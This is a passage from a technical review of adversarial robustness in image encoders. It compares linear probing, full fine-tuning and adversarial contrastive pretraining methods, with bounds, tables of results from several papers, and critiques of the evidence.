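| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| 1, from linear probing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correct answer is 1 in both of the last columns. Every model fits the training data, but the first two are wrong on the new direction. The distortion occurs because the head starts at the wrong value and the encoder does part of the correcting. It doesn't require large early gradients from a random head, since it also occurs when the head starts at zero and sends no gradient into the encoder at first.

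Stopping early would not help either. In the first row, $v$ rises from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this, a lower limit on the error on shifted inputs that holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shifted}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

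$w_\star$ is the true function, $\varphi$ measures how far the starting head is from the right one, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the shifted inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is their spread in the direction where they vary least. $\theta$ is the angle between the directions the encoder uses and those missing from the training data. The theorem assumes that the training inputs leave more than $k$ directions uncovered and that the shifted inputs vary along them.

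The result is strongest for nearly perfect features. With 100 features, a true function of length 1 and a head that starts at zero, the first term in the brackets is at most 0.025. If the features' error is larger than that, the limit is negative and rules nothing out.

Linear probing before fine-tuning reduces the head's initial error, $\varphi$, which leaves less for the encoder to correct. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with perfect features, probing and then fine-tuning has no error on shifted inputs. But linear probing alone has no error in that case either, so the proof cannot explain why the combination beat it by 2.7 points in their experiments.

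They also tested the explanation on real networks. Even when they used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. This fits the theory's prediction about early stopping.

They then measured how far features moved during fine-tuning on a dataset of animals. A class such as "bear" had black bears and sloth bears in training, and brown bears and polar bears in the shifted test. Full fine-tuning moved the features by 0.0188 on average for the familiar animals and 0.0167 for the shifted ones. The shifted features moved less, as predicted, but only 11% less, whereas in the linear model some features do not move at all. The evidence for the remedy is clearer, because full fine-tuning moved both sets of features 17 to 19 times less when it followed linear probing.

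### What the features' sensitivity can guarantee

None of Kumar and colleagues' ten shifts is an attack, so whether their account extends to perturbed examples needs separate evidence. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, studied the frozen case mathematically. For an encoder $g$ followed by a linear classifier with weights $W$, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

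$$L_{\text{adv}} - L_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; \|W\|_\alpha\, C_1\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the increase in loss that an attack can cause. The sum on the right, called the adversarial sensitivity score, is the average distance that the worst perturbation can move the features. $\|W\|_\alpha$ measures the size of the classifier's weights and limits how much the classifier can magnify that movement. $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change as the class scores change. The last term accounts for having only $n$ sample images.

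The proof assumes that the classifier is linear, that the loss lies between 0 and $C_2$ and changes at a rate of at most $C_1$, and that the sample images are drawn independently and were not used to train the model. It assumes nothing about how the encoder was pretrained, so the bound covers self-supervised encoders, although the experiments used encoders pretrained adversarially with labels.

One of those encoders came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When Nern and colleagues added a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, attacks moved its features by 0.98 on average. The relevant size of $W$ was 4.4, and $C_1$ is 2 for the usual classification loss. Apart from the sampling term, the bound on the increase in loss is therefore

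$$0.98 \times 4.4 \times 2 \approx 8.6$$

The measured increase in loss was 0.74. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so the bound allows results far worse than guessing. But it does correctly identify that the size of $W$ matters in practice. Penalising large weights reduced the size of $W$ from 4.4 to 2.1, and the increase in loss fell to 0.46 with the same encoder.

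Their second theorem applies to a single image. For each rival class, they divide the gap between its score and the predicted class's score by the distance between the two classes' rows of weights in $W$. If the features move by no more than the smallest of these values, the prediction cannot change. This condition held for 13.4% of CIFAR-10 test images, while 42.2% of all the test images withstood the attack. Under both theorems, the classifier is safe if attacks hardly move the features, but large movements need not change its predictions. Measuring the movement also requires an attack, and a weak attack will underestimate it.

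Within one encoder, however, the sensitivity score was a useful predictor of robust accuracy and needed no labels. For an encoder adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, the score rose from 2.75 on Intel Image (scene photographs) to 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small clothing pictures), while robust accuracy after linear probing fell from about 85% to about 16% and about 0%.

### Probing first, under attack

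Full fine-tuning changes the encoder, so a sensitivity score measured beforehand no longer bounds the damage an attack can do. Nern and colleagues tested the same three methods as Kumar and colleagues, but under adversarial attack. Each entry gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | New task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
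| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

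With the CIFAR-100 encoder, linear probing gave the highest robust accuracy and the lowest clean accuracy on every task, which, taken alone, would suggest that full fine-tuning destroys robustness. With the ImageNet encoder, full fine-tuning did better on both measures. Nern and colleagues think linear probing probably failed there because of the shift from ImageNet photographs to tiny images enlarged to the same size. The encoder's features were robust on ImageNet images but very sensitive on the enlarged ones, and a frozen encoder cannot adjust.

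The ImageNet rows also show that full fine-tuning doesn't always reduce robust accuracy to nearly zero, the way it did for Chen and colleagues. They used different encoders, image sizes and pretraining tasks, any of which might explain the difference.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, probing before full fine-tuning, had mixed results. Compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, it raised robust accuracy in four of the six cases, by 19.6 points in one and 0.1 in another, and lowered it in the other two, by 2.5 and 4.0 points. Starting with a better head reduces one cause of damage to the encoder, but the loss in clean fine-tuning still has no term that rewards robustness.

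### Eight ordinary encoders under attack

Most public encoders have had no adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* compared seven such self-supervised encoders with one trained on labels. All eight are ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers adapted them to nine other datasets with linear probing and with full fine-tuning, using only natural images, and then attacked them.

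They used 18 attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image, as PGD does, and 16 that produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image. They measured vulnerability by the relative loss of accuracy. MoCo v3's accuracy, for example, fell from 74.57% on clean ImageNet images to an average of 34.04% under the per-image attacks, a relative drop of 54%.

The study then tested whether the encoders most vulnerable on ImageNet were also the most vulnerable on the new datasets. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the two drops, which would be 1 if plotting one against the other gave a rising straight line.

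| Adaptation to the new datasets | Per-image attacks | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.93 |

The study concludes that full fine-tuning changes a network's vulnerability to per-image attacks but leaves its vulnerability to universal perturbations largely unchanged. One plausible reason is that several of the universal attacks target the early layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges and change little during fine-tuning.

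Under per-image attacks, the encoder trained on labels had the second-largest average drop of the eight encoders after linear probing (63%), but the third-smallest after full fine-tuning (47%). Linear probing results alone could therefore suggest a clear robustness advantage for self-supervised pretraining that mostly disappears when users fine-tune the whole network.

Eight encoders are very few for comparing correlations. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.88 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and the interval for 0.36 runs from −0.46 to 0.85. The overlap between these intervals isn't enough to tell whether the correlations differ, because both use the same ImageNet scores. A test that accounts for this gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the difference could be due to chance. Two of the encoders, Barlow Twins and VICReg, also have almost identical scores, which further reduces the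 independent evidence. The correlation of 0.93 for universal perturbations is more certain, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.99.

Averaging over nine datasets also hides large differences between them. In the study's figures for Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the per-image drops after linear probing and after full fine-tuning have a correlation of about 0.74. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is about −0.84, so the encoders that looked most vulnerable while frozen tended to be the least vulnerable after full fine-tuning. The low overall correlation may therefore arise because the relationship differs between datasets, rather than because the two drops are generally unrelated.

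Attack strength matters too. The weaker PGD setting allows each pixel value to change by 0.25 and the stronger one by 1, apparently in units of 1/255. Chen and colleagues allowed a change eight times as large as the stronger setting. Even so, the stronger setting left every encoder below 2% accuracy on ImageNet, while changing a single pixel barely affected any of them. Attacks of intermediate strength therefore contribute most to the differences between the encoders' average scores.

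Full fine-tuning on natural images reduced the average per-image drop here from 60% to 49%, but in the previous experiments it completely removed the robustness of Chen and colleagues' encoders. These results are compatible because the ordinary encoders tested here had almost no resistance to strong attacks for fine-tuning to remove, and a classifier that fits its task better can withstand more of the weak attacks.

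### Does the encoder or the classifier fail?

To find where the vulnerability arises, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* measured how much an attack changes the encoder's features $f$ and how much it changes the class scores $l$ that the classifier computes from them. It used FGSM, the single-step attack, and two ratios:

$$D = \frac{\text{mean}\,(1-\cos(l, l_{\text{adv}}))}{\text{mean}\,(1-\cos(f, f_{\text{adv}}))} \qquad M = \frac{\text{mean}\,\|l-l_{\text{adv}}\|_2}{\text{mean}\,\|f-f_{\text{adv}}\|_2}$$

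The direction ratio $D$ compares how far an attack turns the scores with how far it turns the features. If the cosine between the original and attacked features is 0.9, and the same cosine for the scores is 0.7, then $D = 0.3/0.1 = 3$, so the classifier has tripled the change in direction. The magnitude ratio $M$ compares the distances they move. A high value of either ratio suggests that the classifier amplifies the damage. The caption of the study's table labels high values as dominated by the encoder, but that contradicts both the formulas and the study's discussion.

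After linear probing on CIFAR-10, SwAV, a self-supervised encoder trained by grouping images into clusters, had a $D$ of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy. SimCLR had a $D$ of 1.5 and lost 58%. After full fine-tuning, SwAV's $D$ fell to 1.7 and its accuracy loss to 17%. The study suggests that a linear classifier on a frozen encoder can do little to compensate for disturbed features, while full fine-tuning lets the network stabilise its predictions.

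The statistical evidence for this is limited. Together, the two ratios explained 56% to 85% of the variation between encoders in how much accuracy dropped after linear probing, but only 5% to 52% after full fine-tuning. With eight encoders, two unrelated predictors would explain about 29% on average.

Another weakness of $M$ is that it depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature and doubling every classifier weight doubles $M$ without changing the predictions. SwAV's $M$ of 17.4 on ImageNet, compared with 3.0 for the encoder trained on labels, may therefore partly reflect the scale of its features. The sensitivity score in Nern and colleagues' bound also depends on this scale, but the bound's factor for the classifier's weights cancels the effect. $D$ is unaffected because cosines don't depend on vector length.

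The single-step results also conflict with the study's main claim that self-supervised encoders are more robust after linear probing. When frozen, the encoder trained on labels had the smallest drop of all eight on both CIFAR-10, at 53%, and CIFAR-100. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it had the largest drop, at 35%, and SwAV went from the largest drop to the smallest. The main claim describes an average over many datasets and attacks, and does not hold for each of them.

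### Tuning an encoder once for many tasks

An encoder would be more useful if its robustness carried over to new tasks without another round of adversarial fine-tuning. In 2026, Lei and colleagues proposed ZePAD for this purpose. It adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders once and trains a third on local natural images. For each new task, it trains a new classifier on top of each encoder. Lei and colleagues call robustness that carries over in this way persistent robustness, but the term does not mean that the robustness survives full clean fine-tuning.

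The three classifiers then vote, and more confident ones count for more. If a classifier's highest class probability is $m$, its vote has a weight proportional to

$$c = m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

If the three classifiers' highest probabilities are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.5, the most confident classifier gets 74% of the total weight, compared with 46% if the votes were proportional to $m$. The design relies on the adversarially tuned encoders being more confident on perturbed images and the third encoder being more confident on clean ones.

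Lei and colleagues tested this with encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, averaging over eleven pretraining methods. They compared adversarial tuning on the new task's own images with a single round on CIFAR-10. The new tasks were STL10 (object photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and SVHN (house numbers).

| Robust accuracy (%) | STL10 | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended encoder | 52.03 | 17.22 | 13.11 |
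| ZePAD, adversarially tuned on the task's own images | 73.13 | 74.93 | 86.97 |
| ZePAD, adversarially tuned once on CIFAR-10 | 73.19 | 55.00 | 59.47 |

Much of the robustness carried over, and clean accuracy was higher than for the undefended encoder in all three cases. Tuning once caused no loss on STL10, whose pictures resemble CIFAR-10's, but it caused a loss of about 20 points on the traffic signs and about 27 on the house numbers.

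The attacker in these tests knows the public encoder's pretraining method and data but has no access to the defended system. A group of encoders can more easily look robust against such an attacker, because a perturbation computed for one may not work on the others. In a test on animal photographs, the undefended self-supervised encoder DINO had 35.46% robust accuracy. Adding the other encoders without adversarial fine-tuning raised this to 59.40%, and adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 74.71%. Combining encoders therefore produced about three fifths of the improvement without making any one of them more robust.

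## Do encoders pretrained on adversarial examples learn more general features?

Most public encoders have little resistance to strong attacks. Adversarial contrastive learning tries to build resistance during pretraining by attacking the images in SimCLR's matching task. The resulting features could generalise better by staying robust on tasks and datasets that the pretraining did not include, or by improving accuracy on new natural images. Most of the evidence for improved accuracy comes from encoders trained with labels.

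### An attack that needs no labels

Because pretraining has no labels to attack, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, attacked the identity of the image instead. Their method, RoCL, does the following for each photograph:

1. It makes two random views by cropping, flipping and recolouring the photograph.
2. It perturbs one view with PGD to raise the contrastive loss. This makes the view's vector less similar to its partner's and more similar to those of other photographs.
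3. It updates the network to pull the vectors of both views and the perturbed view together, and to push them away from the other photographs.

Suppose a view has a cosine of 0.9 with its partner and 0.3 with the only other view in the comparison, and the constant $\tau$ is 0.5. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-1.2})$, or 0.26. If the attack lowers the first cosine to 0.4 and raises the second to 0.7, the loss becomes $\log(1+e^{0.6})$, or 1.04. This roughly quadruples the loss and requires no label for the photograph.

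Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, perturbed both views and also kept the clean pair. The loss for their method, ACL, is

$$\min_{\theta,\,b,\,b_{\text{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell(x_1, x_2;\,\theta, b) \;+\; \max_{\delta_1,\delta_2}\, \ell(x_1+\delta_1,\, x_2+\delta_2;\,\theta, b_{\text{adv}})\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is SimCLR's loss, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two views, and each perturbation $\delta$ changes a pixel value by at most 8/255. Both pairs use the same weights $\theta$, but each has its own parameters, $b$ or $b_{\text{adv}}$, for batch normalisation, the layers that rescale features to a standard average and spread. Jiang and colleagues separated them because clean and perturbed images produce features with different statistics. With a single shared set, robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning fell from 52.82%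 to 40.10%. For later tasks, they normally use $b_{\text{adv}}$.

### Changes to the recipe

RoCL and ACL perturb small, distorted crops, whereas an attacker perturbs whole photographs. Fan and colleagues' method, AdvCL, therefore perturbs the whole photograph and keeps the two distorted views clean. With a clean linear classifier, this gave 50.19% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.51% for a version with two clean and two perturbed crops. They also added a view containing only the photograph's fine detail. They present this as one of their two main findings, but it raised robust accuracy by only 0.26 points, less than one standard error. They gained more by grouping the images according to another encoder's features and training the network to predict each image's group. Removing this task lowered robust accuracy from 50.45% to 48.89% and clean accuracy by 3 points.

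Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, found another problem with distorted crops. If two images of different classes differ by no more than 16/255 in every pixel value, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can make them identical, and then no classifier can be right about both. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are further apart than that, but their crops may not be. For example, a crop from a cat image and a crop from a bird image can both be entirely black or entirely white.

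Mild distortions avoid this problem, but they make the matching task too easy to teach good features. Luo and colleagues' method, DynACL, starts with strong distortions and weakens them in steps of 5% every 50 epochs, until almost none remain. It also gives the perturbed pair more weight in the loss over time. With a clean linear classifier, DynACL reached 45.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.62% for ACL and 41.79% for the best constant distortion strength. A variant, DynACL++, then groups the images by the encoder's own features and trains for another 35 epochs to predict the groups.

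DeACL, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, separates the two goals. They first train an ordinary SimCLR encoder $f_1$. Then they train a second encoder $f_2$ adversarially, with the first one's feature vectors in place of labels:

$$L = d\big(f_2(x), f_1(x)\big) + 2\,d\big(f_2(x_{\text{adv}}), f_2(x)\big)$$

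Here $d$ is a cosine-based distance. The first term keeps the useful features and the second keeps them stable under attack. The main advantage is speed. If self-supervised learning needs ten times as many iterations as supervised learning, and an attack makes each iteration six times as slow, combining self-supervised learning with adversarial training takes 60 times as long as ordinary supervised training. Doing one after the other takes about 16 times as long.

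The second encoder did almost as well starting from random weights (44.63% accuracy under AutoAttack) as from the first encoder's weights (45.31%), so the feature vectors alone can provide most of what it needs from the first encoder. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) applies the same objective to encoders that have already had ordinary pretraining.

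### Three tests of the same encoder

Researchers evaluate these encoders in three ways. Standard linear fine-tuning, or linear probing, freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on clean images. Adversarial linear fine-tuning also freezes the encoder but trains the classifier on perturbed images. Adversarial full fine-tuning trains both the encoder and the classifier on perturbed images. Luo and colleagues used all three on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

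| Adversarial pretraining | Standard linear | Adversarial linear | Adversarial full |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 84.35 / 46.23 | 83.22 / 47.00 | 80.23 / 48.96 |
| RoCL | 77.90 / 26.12 | 75.62 / 29.69 | 78.51 / 45.02 |
| ACL | 79.32 / 37.62 | 76.57 / 40.91 | 82.11 / 49.46 |
| AdvCL, groups from a CIFAR-10 encoder | 73.23 / 37.46 | 73.15 / 37.28 | 82.31 / 48.58 |
| AdvCL, groups from an ImageNet encoder | 80.85 / 42.57 | 79.41 / 42.54 | 83.27 / 49.97 |
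| DynACL | 77.41 / 45.04 | 72.87 / 45.72 | 81.84 / 50.54 |
| DynACL++ | 79.81 / 46.46 | 78.84 / 47.95 | 81.94 / 50.31 |

A high robust score is hardest to get on the standard linear test, because the classifier is trained only on clean images and will use any feature that predicts the label. It can be robust only if the features it relies on happen to be robust.

If an encoder does badly on that test but well with an adversarially trained classifier, it has robust features that the clean classifier underused, as in the earlier example with one strong feature and fifty weak ones. Adversarial training of the classifier improved ACL's result by only 3.29 points here, but in Jiang and colleagues' own test, under PGD, it raised accuracy from 30.31% to 44.22%. AdvCL gained nothing from it, so the clean classifier was apparently already about as robust as a linear classifier on AdvCL's features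 could be.

RoCL scored low on both linear tests but reached 45.02% after full fine-tuning, so most of its final robustness appeared only once the encoder could change. The frozen encoder may have lacked robust features, or it may have had them in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

Full adversarial fine-tuning hides most of the differences between encoders. The six self-supervised encoders' scores span 20 points on the standard linear test but less than 6 after full adversarial fine-tuning, where all but RoCL are within 2 points of each other. The standard error is about 0.7 points, so the order of the top few means little. Luo and colleagues also generated perturbations slightly differently when they fine-tuned their own encoders.

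The DynACL++ paper describes its method as the first self-supervised one to outperform adversarial training with labels. On the standard linear test, it leads by 0.23 points, which is effectively a tie. On CIFAR-100, it scores 20.05%, compared with 23.27% for adversarial training with labels.

Several earlier claims that self-supervised encoders match those trained with labels depended on the attack used to test them. Kim and colleagues reported 47.69% accuracy under PGD for RoCL with an adversarially trained linear classifier, compared with 44.50% for adversarial training with labels. Under AutoAttack, RoCL scores 29.69% in the table above and adversarial training with labels scores 47.00%. In Fan and colleagues' tests, AdvCL led the encoder trained with labels by 6 points under PGD but by only 0.35 points under AutoAttack.

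The source of AdvCL's groups matters too, though it's unclear how much. Luo and colleagues measured clean accuracy 7.6 points lower with groups from a CIFAR-10 encoder than with groups from an ImageNet encoder. Fan and colleagues had tried the same substitution and found a drop of only about half a point.

### What the attack in pretraining adds

ACL's two sets of normalisation parameters allow an unusually direct comparison because Jiang and colleagues could switch between them without changing any other weight. Each entry gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD.

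| Normalisation parameters | Standard linear | Adversarial linear | Adversarial full |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the clean pair | 91.02 / 0.20 | 82.63 / 0.28 | 82.46 / 52.36 |
| From the perturbed pair | 79.76 / 30.31 | 74.22 / 44.22 | 82.19 / 52.82 |

With the clean parameters, the frozen encoder was about as accurate as an ordinary SimCLR encoder (91.25%, as reported by Kim and colleagues) and just as easy to attack. With the other set, it lost 11 points of clean accuracy and became moderately robust. Whether the encoder has robust features therefore depends on a small fraction of its parameters. After full adversarial fine-tuning, the choice of parameters made almost no difference.

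Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary SimCLR encoder adversarially, which shows how much the attack in pretraining contributed. Robust accuracy was 49.36% without pretraining, 49.97% with SimCLR and 52.82% with ACL. The attack therefore added 2.85 points, about four standard errors, although this again comes from one run per method. In contrast, ordinary pretraining supplied nearly all the benefit for the rotation and puzzle tasks in the 2020 study by Tianlong Chen and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ACL may also be the better pretraining for ordinary use, since its clean accuracy was 0.62 points higher than SimCLR's. But that difference is about one standard error, and they measured it after adversarial fine-tuning.

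Adversarial contrastive pretraining has a larger advantage when labels are scarce. With labels for only 1% of CIFAR-10, a procedure that first guesses the missing labels and then trains adversarially reached 30.46% robust accuracy without pretraining, 37.75% with the Selfie puzzle and 50.67% with ACL. The difference came largely from the accuracy of the guessed labels, which was 86.73% with ACL and 46.75% with Selfie. The comparison did not include an ordinary SimCLR encoder, which might have guessed just as well. On STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled training images, DynACL++ reached 47.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 29.21% for adversarial training with labels. Most of that gap probably reflects the amount of data each method could use.

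### Robustness on a new dataset

All of these tests used images from the same dataset for pretraining and fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues also pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on STL-10, whose classes largely overlap with CIFAR-10's. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Adversarial pretraining on CIFAR-10 | Standard linear, CIFAR-10 | Standard linear, STL-10 | Adversarial full, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial full, STL-10 |
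|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 42.22 | 22.26 | 46.19 | 33.10 |
| RoCL | 28.38 | 18.65 | 47.88 | 29.40 |
| ACL | 39.13 | 25.29 | 49.27 | 32.50 |
| AdvCL | 42.57 | 25.74 | 49.77 | 34.70 |

On CIFAR-10, ACL with a frozen encoder scored 3.1 points below pretraining with labels, but on STL-10 it scored 3.0 points above. When pretrained on CIFAR-100, ACL likewise went from 3.2 points behind to 2.2 ahead. This is the best evidence in these papers that self-supervised adversarial pretraining produces robust features that are less tied to one dataset. However, RoCL stayed behind pretraining with labels, and ACL's advantage disappeared when full adversarial fine-tuning updated the encoder.

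AdvCL's results are harder to interpret because its groups came from an encoder trained on ImageNet, and STL-10's images also come from ImageNet. With a linear classifier, AdvCL reached 63.73% clean accuracy on STL-10, 8 points above ACL, but some of that lead may come from the encoder's ImageNet training.

Kim and colleagues transferred RoCL between the two CIFAR datasets and compared it with published results for a larger network adversarially trained with labels. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, RoCL had 45.84% clean and 15.33% robust accuracy, while the larger network had 41.59% and 11.63%. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, RoCL's accuracy was 1.88 points higher on clean images and 0.92 points higher under attack. Because RoCL's scores fell so much under AutoAttack, the robust figures are weak evidence until they are retested.

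DynACL might transfer to other datasets less well than its scores on one dataset suggest. By the end of pretraining, its training images are nearly undistorted CIFAR-10 photographs, so they closely resemble the CIFAR-10 test images. Luo and colleagues always pretrained and fine-tuned on the same dataset, so their results can't rule this out.

### Accuracy on new natural images

The second meaning of generality concerns natural images, with no attack at test time. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ImageNet classifiers with labels, some normally and some adversarially. They adapted these classifiers to twelve other datasets using only natural images, and measured clean accuracy. For each dataset, they chose the best architecture and perturbation limit in one set of runs, then reported the average of ten new runs.

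| Clean accuracy (%) | Linear, normal pretraining | Linear, adversarial pretraining | Full, normal pretraining | Full, adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

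With a linear classifier, adversarial pretraining had the higher average on all twelve datasets. The average gain was 5.2 points, but more than half of that came from the two CIFAR datasets, and the other ten gained 2.7 points on average. With full fine-tuning, the average gain shrank to 0.75 points. Adversarial pretraining was significantly better on eight datasets and statistically tied on the other four.

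This is surprising because the adversarially trained models were much worse at ImageNet, and accuracy there usually predicts how well a model transfers. In one architecture, adversarial training reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78%, yet CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer rose from 96.08% to 97.27%. Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but that training for robustness lowers accuracy. To test this, they compared six architectures with the same perturbation limit. ImageNet accuracy then explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy.

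Salman and colleagues limited the total size of each perturbation, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. The best limit was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for the other datasets. A total of 3 spread evenly over an ImageNet-sized picture changes each pixel value by only about 2/255.

Salman and colleagues suspect that the best perturbation limit depends on how fine the differences between classes are. If two classes differ only in one pixel, by 0.5, a network trained to ignore all changes of up to 1 will ignore the difference between them. CIFAR images are tiny, and enlarging them for an ImageNet model turns each pixel into a block of many, so the differences between classes become large. To test this idea, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all the datasets to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again. The effect of the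 perturbation limit then looked much the same across datasets. The largest gains in the table may therefore depend on enlarging small images, and a user with detailed photographs should expect smaller gains.

An encoder can also transfer better to natural images without its robustness transferring. Nern and colleagues' frozen ImageNet encoder, for example, did well on clean CIFAR-10 images but badly on attacked ones.

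### Would this hold without labels?

Answering this question would require pretraining two encoders on the same self-supervised task, one with adversarial examples and one without, then fine-tuning both on new natural datasets. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues included the ordinary encoder in their transfer experiments. Kim and colleagues did compare the two on CIFAR-10 itself, where RoCL's clean accuracy with a linear classifier was 83.71% and SimCLR's was 91.25%. That gap doesn't show that RoCL's features would transfer worse, because Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained models also lost accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and did better only on other datasets.

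The contrastive methods may bring a smaller benefit as they stand. They all allow each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. Salman and colleagues got the best results with smaller changes. The largest limit that was best for any dataset allowed an average change about a quarter of that size, and the best limits for most datasets were far smaller. The two kinds of limit are not equivalent, but a network trained to ignore changes as large as 8/255 could lose fine detail that a new task needs.

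Researchers who want better accuracy from adversarial pretraining often don't alter the pixels. Qi and Shah describe contrastive methods that attack the feature vectors instead. AdCo, for example, stores a set of vectors that the network must distinguish from each image, and trains them to raise the contrastive loss. This moves the vectors towards the images they are compared with, so the network has to learn finer distinctions. The aim is to stop it from solving the pretraining task with superficial features. Qi and Shah list the relationship between robustness in the pretraining task and accuracy on later tasks as an open question.

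### A theory of robustness that carries over

Theory can specify exactly what one round of adversarial pretraining passes on to new tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* does this for a simplified transformer with fixed weights, which receives $N$ clean labelled examples of a new task as part of its input, followed by an attacked example to classify. An input with label $y$, which is 1 or −1, has the form

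$$x = y\,U a$$

where $a$ is a list of feature values from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $U$ is a random rotation. Every task has the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and only the rotation changes. A new task therefore has features of the same strength and noisiness, pointing in new directions.

If the attacker can change the input by a total of $R$, the best possible classifier is linear, with weights

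$$w = U(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2 = R$$

Without an attack, $\tau$ is zero. If the features vary independently, each gets a weight equal to its average divided by its variance, so a feature with a small average can get a large weight if it has little noise. A stronger attack raises $\tau$ and shifts the weight towards features with large averages.

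If one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, another has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04, and $R$ is 0.3, then $\tau$ is about 0.32.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | 1 and 5 | 92% | 63% |
| Best under attack | 0.76 and 0.56 | 87% | 78% |

The clean examples let the network find the rotation, because the average of $yx$ is $U\mu$. Each extra layer can apply the covariance once more, so a network with $L$ layers can combine $\mu, \Sigma\mu, \dots, \Sigma^{L-1}\mu$. This is enough if $L$ is at least the number of different variances among the features that carry information about the label.

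But clean examples contain no information about the attack, so the network has to acquire the right $\tau$ in pretraining. After adversarial pretraining on $T$ tasks, the error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

and both terms have to shrink for the network to approach the optimum. Ordinary pretraining in effect teaches the network to use $\tau = 0$. With two or more different variances, its error under attack stays a fixed distance above the optimum, even with unlimited tasks and examples. With only one, $\tau$ changes the length of $w$ but not its direction, so ordinary pretraining does just as well.

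The two-feature example also shows why more data does not remove the loss of clean accuracy. The network with the right $\tau$ for the attack loses 5 points of accuracy on clean images because it relies less on the quiet, weak feature. Robustness also requires more examples of the new task. To get within the same fixed distance of the best possible error, the network needs one example when inputs are clean, but when they are attacked, the number it needs grows with the square root of the number of features.

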